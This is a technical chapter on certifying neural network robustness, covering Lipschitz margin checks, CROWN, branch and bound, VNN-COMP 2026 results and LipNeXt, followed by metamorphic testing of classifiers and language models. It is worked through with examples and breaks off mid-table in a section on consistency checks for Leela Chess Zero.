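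## Turning a sensitivity bound into a certificate

Whether a network's predicted class can change depends on both the Lipschitz constant and the margin, because a class with a large lead can lose some of it and still have the highest score. Comparing the two numbers gives a simple robustness certificate.

### The margin check

Take one competing class. Let m(x) be the margin over that class at input x, K a Lipschitz constant for the margin, and r the perturbation radius. For every x′ within r of x,

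m(x′) ≥ m(x) − K‖x − x′‖ ≥ m(x) − Kr.

If m(x) > Kr, the margin stays positive throughout the ball, so the competing class can't get the higher score. The engineer repeats the check for each competing class, and the certified radius is the smallest m(x)/K across these classes. The check takes milliseconds per input, and Murray ran it on all 500,000 test examples of a particle-physics task.

At (1, 2) the example network has a margin of 3, and the margin's Lipschitz constant is 2, so the check certifies every radius below 3/2 = 1.5. The true radius is 2, because the network outputs class 2 only if x₂ is negative, and the nearest such inputs lie just past (1, 0). The certified radius is smaller because the check applies the maximum rate of decrease, 2 per unit, over the whole distance. On a straight line from (1, 2) to (1, 0), the margin actually falls by 1 over the first unit and by 2 over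 the second.

A failed check therefore does not show whether the predicted class changes within the ball. At radius 1.8, the example fails the check even though the network assigns class 1 to every input in the ball.

The result also depends on which constant goes into the check:

| Constant used at (1, 2) | Value | Radius | Valid certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two scores' own constants | 2√2 | 1.06 | Yes |
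| Constant of the margin | 2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Slope of the margin at (1, 2) | √2 | 2.12 | No |

The sum comes from the basic method of Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, which assumes that the winning score falls and the competing score rises, each as fast as it can. They also give a tighter version that uses the margin's own constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) starts from a constant for the whole score vector. With Euclidean distances, the difference between two scores can change up to √2 times as much as the vector does, so the engineer has to multiply that constant by √2. The resulting radius can be much smaller than the one from the margin's constant. For the output matrix with rows (5, 0) and (5, 1), it is about a tenth as large.

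The largest radius, 2.12, is wrong. It comes from the slope of √2, which is easy to compute but applies only while the second ReLU is off, and that ReLU can switch on 0.71 away from (1, 2). The input (1, −0.1) is 2.1 away from (1, 2), inside the radius, but its scores are (0.9, 1.1), so the network outputs class 2.

Using a local Lipschitz constant avoids this mistake, but the constant holds only in the ball for which the engineer computed it. In the example, the local constant of √2 can certify a radius of at most 0.7. For any ball of radius above 0.71, the local constant is 2, and the best certificate is again 1.5.

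The certified radius also depends on the norm. If each of n inputs can change by up to r (an L∞ radius of r), the Euclidean length of the change can reach r√n. For a 28-by-28 image, n is 784 and √n is 28, so a Euclidean radius of 1.58 guarantees an L∞ radius of only 0.056, about 14 of the 255 steps from black to white.

### Splitting the input set

Interval propagation gives a second route to a certificate: compute a range for the margin over the whole input set, and check that its lower end is positive. Suppose each input of the example network can change by up to 1, so that x₁ lies in [0, 2] and x₂ in [1, 3]. The first score then lies in [1, 5] and the second in [0, 1]. The lower bound on the margin is 1 − 1 = 0, which is not positive, so the check fails. (Here the tie rule would rescue the prediction, but verifiers usually look for a strictly positive margin.)

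The bound is poor because it combines the lowest first score, at x₁ = 0, with the highest second score, at x₁ = 2. Cutting the range of x₁ at 1 keeps those two cases apart:

| Part | First score | Second score | Margin at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ in [0, 1] | [1, 4] | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ in [1, 2] | [2, 5] | [0, 1] | 1 |

The margin is therefore at least 1 on the whole box, and this bound is exact. Cutting x₂ at 2 instead would have left the bound at 0, because the scores on the part with x₂ in [1, 2] would still range over [1, 4] and [0, 1]. A verifier that cuts the wrong input doubles its work without improving the bound.

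Xiang and colleagues use a simpler split, covering the input set with equal square cells. They run the network at each cell's centre and add the maximum sensitivity for the cell's radius to get the cell's output range. The network is unsafe if any centre gives an unsafe output, and safe if every cell's output range is safe. Otherwise the result is "uncertain".

On their small tanh network with two inputs, they covered the unit square with finer and finer cells:

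| Cell radius | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.044 s |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.053 s |
| 0.025 | 400 | 0.086 s |
| 0.0125 | 1,600 | 0.251 s |

Each refinement tightened the estimate of the outputs. In a second test, the first output had to stay between −3.7 and −1.5. Fifteen cells were not enough to determine whether it did, but 60 were.

Xiang and colleagues verified a network that predicts the position of the end of a two-jointed robot arm from its joint angles. Verification was useful because the safety property covered angles from 60 to 120 degrees, while the training data covered only 75 to 105 degrees. With a cell radius of 0.05 radians, the result was "uncertain". They then ran the network on 5,000 random inputs and found no violation, but this didn't prove it safe. They proved it safe by reducing the radius to 0.02 radians, which, based on the sizes of the region and the cells,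 increased the number of cells from about 120 to about 730.

Dividing the input box into equal cells quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. A box with n sides of length 1 needs (1/(2δ))ⁿ cells of radius δ, rounding 1/(2δ) up to a whole number. With δ = 0.1, two inputs need 25 cells, the five inputs of ACAS Xu need 3,125, ten inputs need almost 10 million, and a 28-by-28 image needs about 10⁵⁴⁸. The largest run above processed about 6,400 cells a second. At that speed, ten inputs would take about 25 minutes and twenty about 470 years.

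### Linear bounds and CROWN

Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. Interval propagation forgets which inputs produced a range, whereas CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, keeps the bounds as linear functions of the inputs. To find a lower bound on a margin, it works as follows:

1. Find a range [l, u] for the weighted sum that enters each ReLU.
2. If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes the sum on unchanged. If u is at most 0, it outputs 0. Both cases are exact.
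3. If the range includes both signs, the ReLU is unstable. Enclose it between two straight lines. The upper one joins (l, 0) to (u, u), and the lower one goes through the origin with any slope from 0 to 1.
4. Work back from the margin to the inputs. Replace each unstable ReLU with its lower line if it adds to the margin, and with its upper line if it subtracts from it.
5. The result is a linear function that never exceeds the margin. Find its minimum over the box by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the function smaller.

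On the same box, the first sum ranges over [1, 5], so the first ReLU is on. The second sum, x₁ − x₂, ranges over [−3, 1], so the second ReLU is unstable. Its upper line is (x₁ − x₂ + 3)/4. The margin is the first ReLU minus the second, which gives

margin ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 3)/4 = 0.75x₁ + 1.25x₂ − 0.75.

The function's minimum is 0.5, at (0, 1), so CROWN proves robustness on this box without any cuts, although the true minimum is 1.

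The method recovers some of the precision that intervals lose because it keeps x₁ and x₂ in the formula, so contributions can cancel before the minimum is computed. If both ReLUs are on throughout the box, the formula simplifies to 2x₂ and the bound is exact.

Every choice of slope for the lower line gives a valid bound, so α-CROWN can use gradient ascent to find slopes that raise the bound. This doesn't change the result in the example, because the only unstable ReLU subtracts from the margin and is therefore bounded by its upper line.

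CROWN can also fail to certify a region where the network is robust. Suppose each input can change by up to 1.2, so that x₁ lies in [−0.2, 2.2] and x₂ in [0.8, 3.2]. The network is robust on this whole box, but the same calculation gives a lower bound of −0.1. The margin check also fails, because the corners of the box are 1.7 from its centre and the certified radius is 1.5.

### Branch and bound

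When the bound is too weak, a verifier can split on the state of an unstable ReLU instead of cutting an input's range. In the larger box, it splits on the second ReLU:

- If the ReLU is off, the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.6 anywhere in the box.
- If the ReLU is on, the margin is 2x₂, which is at least 1.6.

The margin is therefore at least 0.6, which is exact. Intervals alone would have given −0.8.

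A branch-and-bound verifier usually starts with an attack, which looks for a counterexample by moving the input in the direction that lowers the margin. If the attack fails, the verifier bounds the margin over the whole input set. If the bound isn't positive, the verifier splits the set in two and bounds each part. It discards any part with a positive bound and splits the others again, until no part is left, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

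For a ReLU network, this search can in principle settle every case, because once a branch fixes the state of every ReLU, linear programming can find the exact minimum on that branch. The number of branches can double with each unstable ReLU, so good bounds matter most near the start, where a single one can remove half the search.

The example was easy because we could ignore the condition that defines each branch. In the "off" branch, x₁ can't exceed x₂, but we got the bound of 0.6 without using that. In deeper networks, leaving these conditions out can make the bounds useless. β-CROWN includes each condition in the bound with an adjustable multiplier, and this takes little enough computation that it can process many branches at once on a graphics processor. NeuralSAT, another verifier, uses a technique from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of ReLU states is impossible, it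 records the conflict and avoids that combination in the rest of the search.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verification tools. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all tools on hardware of equal cost, award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. They then rescale the points so that each benchmark, which is a set of related instances, counts equally.

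The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. Ladner and colleagues list thirteen tools, including these five:

| Place | Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% |
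| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% |

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. Vibecheck is new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it nearly matched a verifier that rests on years of published research.

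SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN, with no splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Finding a violation is often easy, and most of the difficulty is in proving that none exists. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and two of the image benchmarks leave out the images that plain CROWN could verify.

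The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (weights and biases) to 138 million. The winner's results on some of the benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% |
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |
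| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

Size is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled every VGG-16 instance but failed on more than a third of those for vision transformers with about a two-thousandth as many parameters. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow changes to only a single pixel, which leaves most ReLUs stable, and the time limits averaged 20 minutes. The transformers have more complicated operations than ReLU, and their makers had filtered out both the easy proofs and the images with known counterexamples. (A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. The organisers penalise a false proof only if someone produces a counterexample, and nobody did.)

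The overall figure of 93.8% partly reflects safeNLP, whose tiny networks account for almost a third of all instances. Without safeNLP, the winner's share is 90.9%. None of these percentages is a verified robust accuracy, because a tool also gets full credit for finding a counterexample. A tool can therefore solve a whole benchmark even if the property fails in most instances. On safeNLP, it failed in 662 of the 1,080.

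### Training networks to pass the check

An ordinary network rarely passes the margin check at a useful radius because nothing in its training keeps the Lipschitz bound small. Leino and colleagues make the check part of the network. They add one extra class, "not certified", whose score is the highest that any competing class could effectively reach within the perturbation radius:

not-certified score = the largest value of y_i + K_i r over all competing classes i,

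where y_i is the score of class i and K_i is the constant of the predicted class's margin over it. If the predicted class still has the highest score, it has passed the margin check. At (1, 2), the example network's scores are 3 and 0. For a radius of 1, the extra score is 0 + 2 × 1 = 2, and the network reports class 1 with a certificate. For a radius of 2 the extra score is 4, and the network declines to answer.

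The usual training method then works without changes. "Not certified" is never the correct label, so training penalises the network whenever that class scores highest. The network can reduce the penalty by increasing its margins or by lowering its Lipschitz bound. The bound is fixed once training ends, so the engineer computes it only once, and each new certificate takes almost no computation beyond running the network.

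The extra class also allows a form of global robustness. If the formula uses radius r/2, no two inputs within r of each other can get different ordinary classes, because a band of uncertified inputs separates the classes. A network that certified no inputs would also satisfy this, so the property means little unless the network's accuracy is reported too.

One objection to this method is that a global constant must cover the steepest part of the network, which may be far from any real image. In response, Leino and colleagues prove that if local constants certify a network as robust on a finite set of inputs, then another function gives those inputs the same classes and can certify them all with a single global constant. Robust inputs of different classes must be more than 2r apart, so one can construct this function by drawing a boundary midway between them and using the distance to the boundary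 as the score. That distance changes at the same rate everywhere, so the local and global constants are equal.

The theorem shows that such a function exists, but not that training will find it or that a product of layer norms would give a tight bound for it. In practice, Leino and colleagues reached 63% verified robust accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, several percentage points better than earlier methods. How many images can be certified depends heavily on the radius. At radius 0.3, about 95% of the MNIST test images received certificates for one of the globally robust networks that Murray studied, which had 98.4% ordinary accuracy.

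On harder tasks, robustness costs a lot of ordinary accuracy. For VNN-COMP, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained image classifiers with a method based on interval bounds, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network for up to 1,000 seconds each. The radii here are L∞ distances:

| Data and radius | Network | Accuracy | Verified robust accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
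| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Raising the radius from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered the standard network's ordinary accuracy by 26 points. Changes within either radius look small to a person.

A low verified robust accuracy can mean either that the network is fragile or that the verifier needed more time. At 2/255, the wide network scores 60.3% and the standard one 66.0%, but the verifier timed out on 14.3% of the wide network's images. If all the timeouts on both networks were robust, the wide network would score 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%, reversing their order.

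### Certificates for two billion parameters

The billion-parameter work that Murray cites is *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). They certified image classifiers, not language models, and designed the architecture around the margin check instead of verifying an existing network.

The main problem to overcome was that products of layer norms grow loose with depth. Hu and colleagues make every large weight matrix orthogonal, which means that it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. Each such layer has norm exactly 1 and amplifies all directions equally, so multiplying the norms loses nothing at these layers. They made three other changes for the same reason:

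- Instead of attention or ordinary convolutions, they shift some of the features to neighbouring positions in the image. They prove that a convolution that treats each channel separately and wraps round at the edges preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with a change of sign.
- Instead of ReLU, they take the absolute value of some entries and leave the rest alone. ReLU wipes out negative values, while this function preserves the size of every entry.
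- At the end, they combine each feature's values across the image by taking their Euclidean length, which can't amplify a change.

The network's overall constant is therefore 1 by construction. Training has to keep the matrices orthogonal, which had been too slow for large models. Hu and colleagues use a fast approximation for each small update, then reset every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each pass through the data.

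They trained separate models for two Euclidean radii on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table compares them with the best smaller models in the paper:

| Model | Parameters | Radius | Accuracy | Verified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| BRONet, with extra synthetic data | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
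| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |

The larger model correctly classifies 41.2% of test images with a certificate that no change to the image of Euclidean length up to 36/255, about 0.14, can alter the predicted class. A different model does this for 22.4% of test images at radius 1. These are worst-case guarantees for the network computed in exact real arithmetic. Hu and colleagues trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and give no bound on how rounding affects the certificates.

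The radii are small in terms of pixels. An ImageNet picture at the usual size has 150,528 colour values. If they all change equally, a Euclidean radius of 36/255 lets each one change by less than a tenth of a step on the 0-to-255 scale, and a radius of 1 by about two-thirds of a step. A radius of 1 also doesn't cover turning a single black pixel white, which changes three colour values from 0 to 1, a Euclidean distance of 1.73.

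Scale helped much more at the larger radius, where the gain over LiResNet was 8.2 points. At 36/255, BRONet came within half a point of the 2-billion-parameter model with less than a twentieth of its size, though it used extra training data. The LipNeXt models also have much lower ordinary accuracy than conventional ImageNet classifiers, which passed 80% before 2020. The model for radius 36/255 reaches 57.0%, and the model for radius 1 reaches 41.0%.

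Randomised smoothing can also certify large classifiers, including networks that have no useful Lipschitz bound. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each, and reports the most common class. A statistical argument then gives a radius within which that class should not change, and the probability that this certificate is false is typically kept below 0.1%. Hu and colleagues object that even this probability is too high for security-critical uses. They add that each image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs, which has limited most evaluations to 1,000 images or fewer. Their own certificates need one run and a comparison of scores.

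The choice between these methods and a verifier such as α,β-CROWN depends largely on whether the network already exists. A verifier can check an existing network as it is, but may run out of time. The margin check is fast for networks of any size, but it generally gives useful results only if developers use a special architecture or training method from the start.

### Robustness evidence in standards and aviation

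The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) sets out how to select, apply and manage formal methods that prove robustness properties of neural networks. Both the margin check and branch and bound fit this description.

In aviation, developers need approval from a certification authority before they can use a network in a safety-critical function. In 2023, Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, published a technical report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, with EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator. The company also contributed a benchmark to VNN-COMP, and in the benchmark's description it calls assessing correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing that a network has no unintended functions.

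The benchmark is an example of what such an assessment might contain. Its three networks estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical part from sensor readings, and Collins wrote three kinds of properties for them. Robustness properties limit how much the estimate can change when between 2 and 16 readings change by 5% to 40%. Monotonicity properties require the estimate to move in the right direction when readings shift by 5% to 20%. The remaining properties require the estimate to fall within a stated range for a given range of readings.

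Seven tools settled all 62 instances in 2026, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17. Verification is feasible for networks of this size (at most 262,000 parameters). A Lipschitz constant could have helped with the robustness properties, but it bounds only the size of a change, so it can't show that an estimate moves in the right direction.

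## Testing whether outputs on related inputs agree

Metamorphic testing checks whether a program's outputs on two or more related inputs follow a rule, called a metamorphic relation. Even if nobody knows how many hours a worn bearing has left, a tester can run the program twice and check that the estimate doesn't go up when a sensor reading that signals wear gets worse.

### Making new tests from old ones

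Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced the method in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998). They observed that testers usually ignored tests that a program had passed, although the results can suggest better tests. One of their examples is a faulty search program that looks at the middle of a sorted list and then skips one entry too many whenever it moves right. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly finds 25 in sixth place. Searching next for the neighbours of 25, 18 and 40, exposes the fault because the program reports that neither is in the list.

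A program might report that the shortest route from c to a through a large network has length 34, which is too hard to check by hand. But the shortest route from a to c must have the same length, and if the route passes through b, the shortest routes from c to b and from b to a must add up to 34. A program that updates its distances wrongly will probably make different mistakes on these searches.

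### The procedure

The example network, f(x₁, x₂) = (max(0, x₁ + x₂), max(0, x₁ − x₂)), is enough to show the steps.

1. Choose a relation, here the network's symmetry: flipping the sign of x₂ should swap the two scores.
2. Justify it. Putting −x₂ into the formula gives (max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₁ + x₂)), which is the original output with its entries swapped. The relation therefore holds for every input.
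3. Generate the follow-up input. The source input (1, 2) gives the follow-up input (1, −2).
4. Set a tolerance. Here it only has to allow for rounding, so 10⁻⁶ is plenty.
5. Run both inputs. A correct program outputs (3, 0) and (0, 3).
6. Diagnose any violation. Check that the follow-up input is what the relation requires, repeat the run, and only then look for a cause.

Suppose a loading error gives both hidden neurons the weights [1, 1]. The program then outputs (3, 3) and (0, 0), which violates the relation. The network has no biases, so doubling an input should also double the scores. The faulty program satisfies this second relation for every input, so testing it would have missed the fault. If the programmer instead forgets the ReLUs, the outputs are (3, −1) and (−1, 3), and the program satisfies both relations for every input.

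The choice of relation therefore matters a great deal. In *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*, Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010) recommend relations that make the two runs take very different paths through the code, because a fault is then less likely to affect both outputs in the same way.

### What a violation proves

A violation can mean quite different things, depending on why the tester expected the relation to hold.

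| Reason to expect the relation | Example | What one violation shows |
|---|---|---|
| The mathematics the code should compute | Flipping x₂ swaps the example network's scores | The code has a fault, if the difference is larger than rounding can explain |
| Experience of how training turns out | Retraining with red and blue swapped gives a similar test loss | Little, unless the difference is larger than the normal variation between runs |
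| What users expect of the answers | A reworded question gets the same answer | At most that an answer is wrong, perhaps because of a learned mistake |

A single violation shows that the code is wrong only if the relation is of the first kind, and it's easy to misjudge which relations qualify. Xie and colleagues wrote down eleven relations for classifiers and tested them on Weka, a widely used machine learning library. One of the methods they tested was k-nearest neighbours, which predicts the most common label among the k training examples closest to a new case. Renaming the labels can change which class Weka predicts, even though you would expect it to change only the name of the class. This happens because when two labels tie, Weka picks whichever comes first in its list, and renaming can change which one that is.

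Deleting all training examples of a label that didn't win can also change the prediction, even when the code is correct. Suppose the seven nearest neighbours are three As, two Bs and two Cs, so the prediction is A. With the Bs gone, the next two neighbours move up, and if both are Cs, C wins by four to three. Xie and colleagues classed five of the eleven relations as unnecessary for this method, meaning that correct code can violate them. They still used these five to look for behaviour that might surprise a user, but did not treat a violation as proof of a fault.

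Weka's other method, naive Bayes, violated relations that Xie and colleagues had classed as necessary, including that shifting or rescaling a feature in both the training data and new cases should not change the prediction. Weka rounds each feature to a multiple of the average gap between its training values. For the values 2, 5, 7, 7 and 10, the average gap is 2.67, so a new case with the value 3.5 rounds to 2.67. If we add 1 to everything, the training values still round to the same multiples as before, but the new case, now 4.5, rounds to 5.33. The program then treats it like the second-lowest training value instead of the lowest.

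Another violation came from Laplace smoothing, which adds one to the count of every label. With eight training examples and six possible labels, a label that never occurs gets a starting probability of 1/14 instead of 0. Xie and colleagues call this a defect, but smoothing is standard and Weka uses it by default. Their relation follows from the unsmoothed formula. A violation shows only that the code departs from the formula in the proof, so the tester has to be sure that the programmers meant to implement that formula.

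Relations of the third kind can reveal failures that overall accuracy does not show. *From Principles to Practice* (2026) reports on a model that classifies parcels of land from satellite images. Its outputs should have moved in a consistent direction with a standard index of green vegetation, but did not in 47.2% of 5,000 pairs, even though its overall accuracy was strong. Extra training and a correction step applied to its outputs reduced the violation rate across four such relations from 24.1% to 3.8%. The correction step imposes the vegetation relation on the outputs, so passing that test afterwards is little evidence of what the model learned.

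### An experiment with planted faults

In *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) measured how many implementation faults metamorphic relations can find. They used two public programs. One recognises handwritten digits with a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier that scores a new image by comparing it with training images using a linear or nonlinear formula called a kernel. The other is a ResNet, a deep convolutional network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes.

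| Program | Change | Retrain? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Reorder the pixels in the same way in every image | Yes | Same classes and scores |
| SVM | Reorder the training examples | Yes | Same classes and scores |
| SVM, nonlinear kernel | Add a constant to every pixel | Yes | Same classes and scores |
| SVM, linear kernel | Multiply a test image by 2 and by 3 | No | Score changes by equal steps |
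| ResNet | Reorder the red, green and blue channels | Yes | Similar test loss |
| ResNet | Rotate or transpose every image | Yes | Similar test loss |
| ResNet | Normalise the test images beforehand | No | Same class and loss |
| ResNet | Multiply the test images by a positive constant | No | Same class and loss |

Both scaling relations have short proofs. A linear SVM gives an image x the score D(x) = w·x + b, where training has fixed the vector w and the number b. Therefore

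D(2x) − D(x) = w·x = D(3x) − D(2x).

With w = (1, −2), b = 0.5 and x = (3, 1), for example, the three scores are 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5.

The ResNet program begins by subtracting an image's mean pixel value μ and dividing by the standard deviation σ. Multiplying every pixel by k also multiplies μ and σ by k, so

(kx − kμ) / (kσ) = (x − μ) / σ,

and k disappears. (The image can't be all one shade, because σ would be 0.) The proof also shows how narrow the test is. If the normalisation is correct, every later layer receives the same numbers in both runs, so the test can't detect a fault in those layers.

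A relation can hold exactly, not just statistically, even when the model is retrained. Training an SVM means solving an optimisation problem that depends on the images only through the kernel, and reordering the pixels leaves the kernel's values unchanged. For the ResNet, reordering the first layer's weights to match reordered colour channels would give exactly the same outputs, so an equally good network exists. But training starts from random weights and moves in small steps, and with reordered data it takes a different path and may not reach that network.

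Dwarakanath and colleagues measured how much the test loss varies when there is no fault. For each of seven combinations of network and data set, they trained the network on every version of the images. At each step they took the standard deviation of the test loss across the versions, and recorded the largest value. This maximum ranged from 0.1 to 4.8 across the seven combinations. They then counted a fault as caught if the maximum exceeded 9.

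To plant faults, they used a tool called MutPy, which makes copies of a program with one small change each, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. Such copies are called mutants. MutPy produced 459 mutants of the ResNet program. Dwarakanath and colleagues discarded those that crashed, those that never affected the output, and those that only altered settings such as the learning rate. That left 16:

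- four changed the loss function
- three reduced the training data
- three changed how the learning rate falls during training
- two interchanged training and testing
- two changed the architecture
- two padded the wrong channels, which also alters the architecture

For the SVM, MutPy produced 52 mutants with the linear kernel and 50 with the nonlinear one. After the same kind of filtering, the same six mutants were left for both kernels.

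The relations caught all 12 SVM cases and 8 of the 16 ResNet mutants, or 20 of 28 (71%) in total. The study is best known for that percentage, which Zhang and colleagues repeat in their survey.

### How much the 71% is worth

The SVM result is weak evidence. Its 12 cases are six mutants counted twice, and all six read the label from the wrong column of the data file. The program then trains on the brightness of some pixel as if it were the digit. Reordering the pixels puts a different pixel in that column and changes the results, so this one relation caught all six. An ordinary accuracy check would almost certainly have caught them too. If we count the six mutants once, the total falls to 14 out of 22, or 64%, and the rate for the ResNet alone is 50%.

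The tests caught eight mutants, but none of the four that altered the ResNet's architecture. One of those four padded the image data in a way that gave the network more adjustable parameters, and it trained about as well as the original under every relation. A network with the wrong architecture still responds to reordered colours much as the correct one does.

The filtering probably also raised the score, because Dwarakanath and colleagues removed mutants such as a mistyped learning rate before counting, though these are implementation faults too. The result also depends on the threshold. Any threshold from 5 to 9 catches the same number of mutants, but two of the eight mutants exceeded 9 by only 0.1, so a threshold of 10 would have missed them. A threshold below 4.8 would have flagged the unmodified program as faulty.

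Computing time also limited the experiment. One full training run took about 105 hours on an ordinary processor, so the researchers used a tenth of the data (5,029 training images and 1,010 test images). Even then, they needed 392 runs of about 10 hours each. A graphics processor (GPU) would have been much faster, but they couldn't use one because GPU results varied from run to run even with the same random seed. Most developers train on GPUs, so for them the 50% figure is an untested estimate.

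### Setting a tolerance

Repeated training runs differ because of random starting weights, random shuffling of the training data, and the GPU's arithmetic. Fixing the random seed removes the first two, but it doesn't make the colour relation exact, because training on reordered data still follows a different path from the same starting weights.

The alternative is to measure the variation and allow for it. Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster*, did this for a network that predicts sales. They trained the network ten times with the same code and recorded one forecast from each run. The forecasts averaged 72.5, with a standard deviation of 14.7. They calculated a 95% range of 63.4 to 81.6 and treated any follow-up result outside it as a sign of a fault.

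This range is much too narrow because the formula gives the uncertainty in the average of ten runs, while the test compares a single new run, which varies more. Two of the ten runs used to calculate the range, with forecasts of 33.3 and 83.2, fall outside it, so the rule would have flagged correct code as faulty both times. If the results follow a normal distribution, the right range for one run is about 38 to 107, which still excludes the forecast of 33.3.

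The wider range causes fewer false alarms but hides more faults. A fault that raised every forecast by 20% would usually go undetected. Averaging over more runs helps, but the tester would need about 126 runs of each version to bring the 95% margin on the difference between two averages down to 5% of the forecast. Relations that don't require retraining are therefore worth looking for, since their tolerance has to cover only rounding.

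In the same study, the relations detected 29 of 44 mutants (66%). A testing team also ran them on an outage-prediction program already in use and found eight issues that the usual validation had missed. Some of these issues came from relations that describe good practice, such as ignoring an extreme outlier, so they weren't necessarily implementation faults.

### Language models and false alarms

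For language models, most relations are of the third kind. For example, the model should give the same answer if a question contains a typo or if someone adds an irrelevant sentence. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 such relations from 44 papers and ran 36 of them on three models from 2023 and 2024, in about 560,000 tests. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relationship between two things in a text.

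On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of tests. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, 14%, and the open model Hermes 2 had the highest, 21%. Rates varied far more between relations than between models. Two relations about logical inference had violation rates near 0%, while another had a rate of 80%. That relation swaps the two parties in a one-way relationship, which should reverse the answer.

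Many of these violations were false alarms. Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 by hand and judged 62% to be genuine. They sampled equally from every combination of model, task and relation, so the genuine share among all violations may differ. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing tool, gives false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and task.

The most common cause of false alarms was a bad follow-up input. One relation misspells a word and expects the same answer, but the tool turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a person might not recognise either. Comparing outputs also caused false alarms, because two free-form answers can mean the same thing in different words. The tool used a small language model to score their similarity from 0 to 1. Where the answers should match, a score above 0.8 counted as agreement, and where they should differ, a score below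 0.4 counted as disagreement. The tool often failed to match "unknown" with a longer statement that meant the same thing. It also raised an alarm if a model described Charles II as the "son" of Charles I in one run and his "successor" in the next, though both are true.

Exact relations don't have this problem. A program that squares numbers must give the same result for x and −x, and checking this requires no judgement about meaning.

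Language models can also answer the same question differently each time. Cho and colleagues reran about 99,000 failed tests, so that each had ten runs in total. 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs, and the researchers concluded that randomness was not a major concern. But only 28% failed every time, so a tester shouldn't expect to reproduce a violation reliably. They didn't rerun the tests that had passed, some of which may have passed by luck.

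Diagnosis is the hardest step for these models. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that in ordinary software, a programmer can trace a failed test to a place in the code, fix it, and test again. In a language model, the cause may lie in billions of parameters, and the tester may never have seen the training data. A developer can reword the prompt or filter the outputs, but the cause may remain.

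### Checks on answers that nobody can verify

Relations are especially useful when no person could supply the right answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. Leela rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). No human can say whether a rating of 0.3 is right. But if a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same.

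| Change to the position | Positions | Rating moves by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
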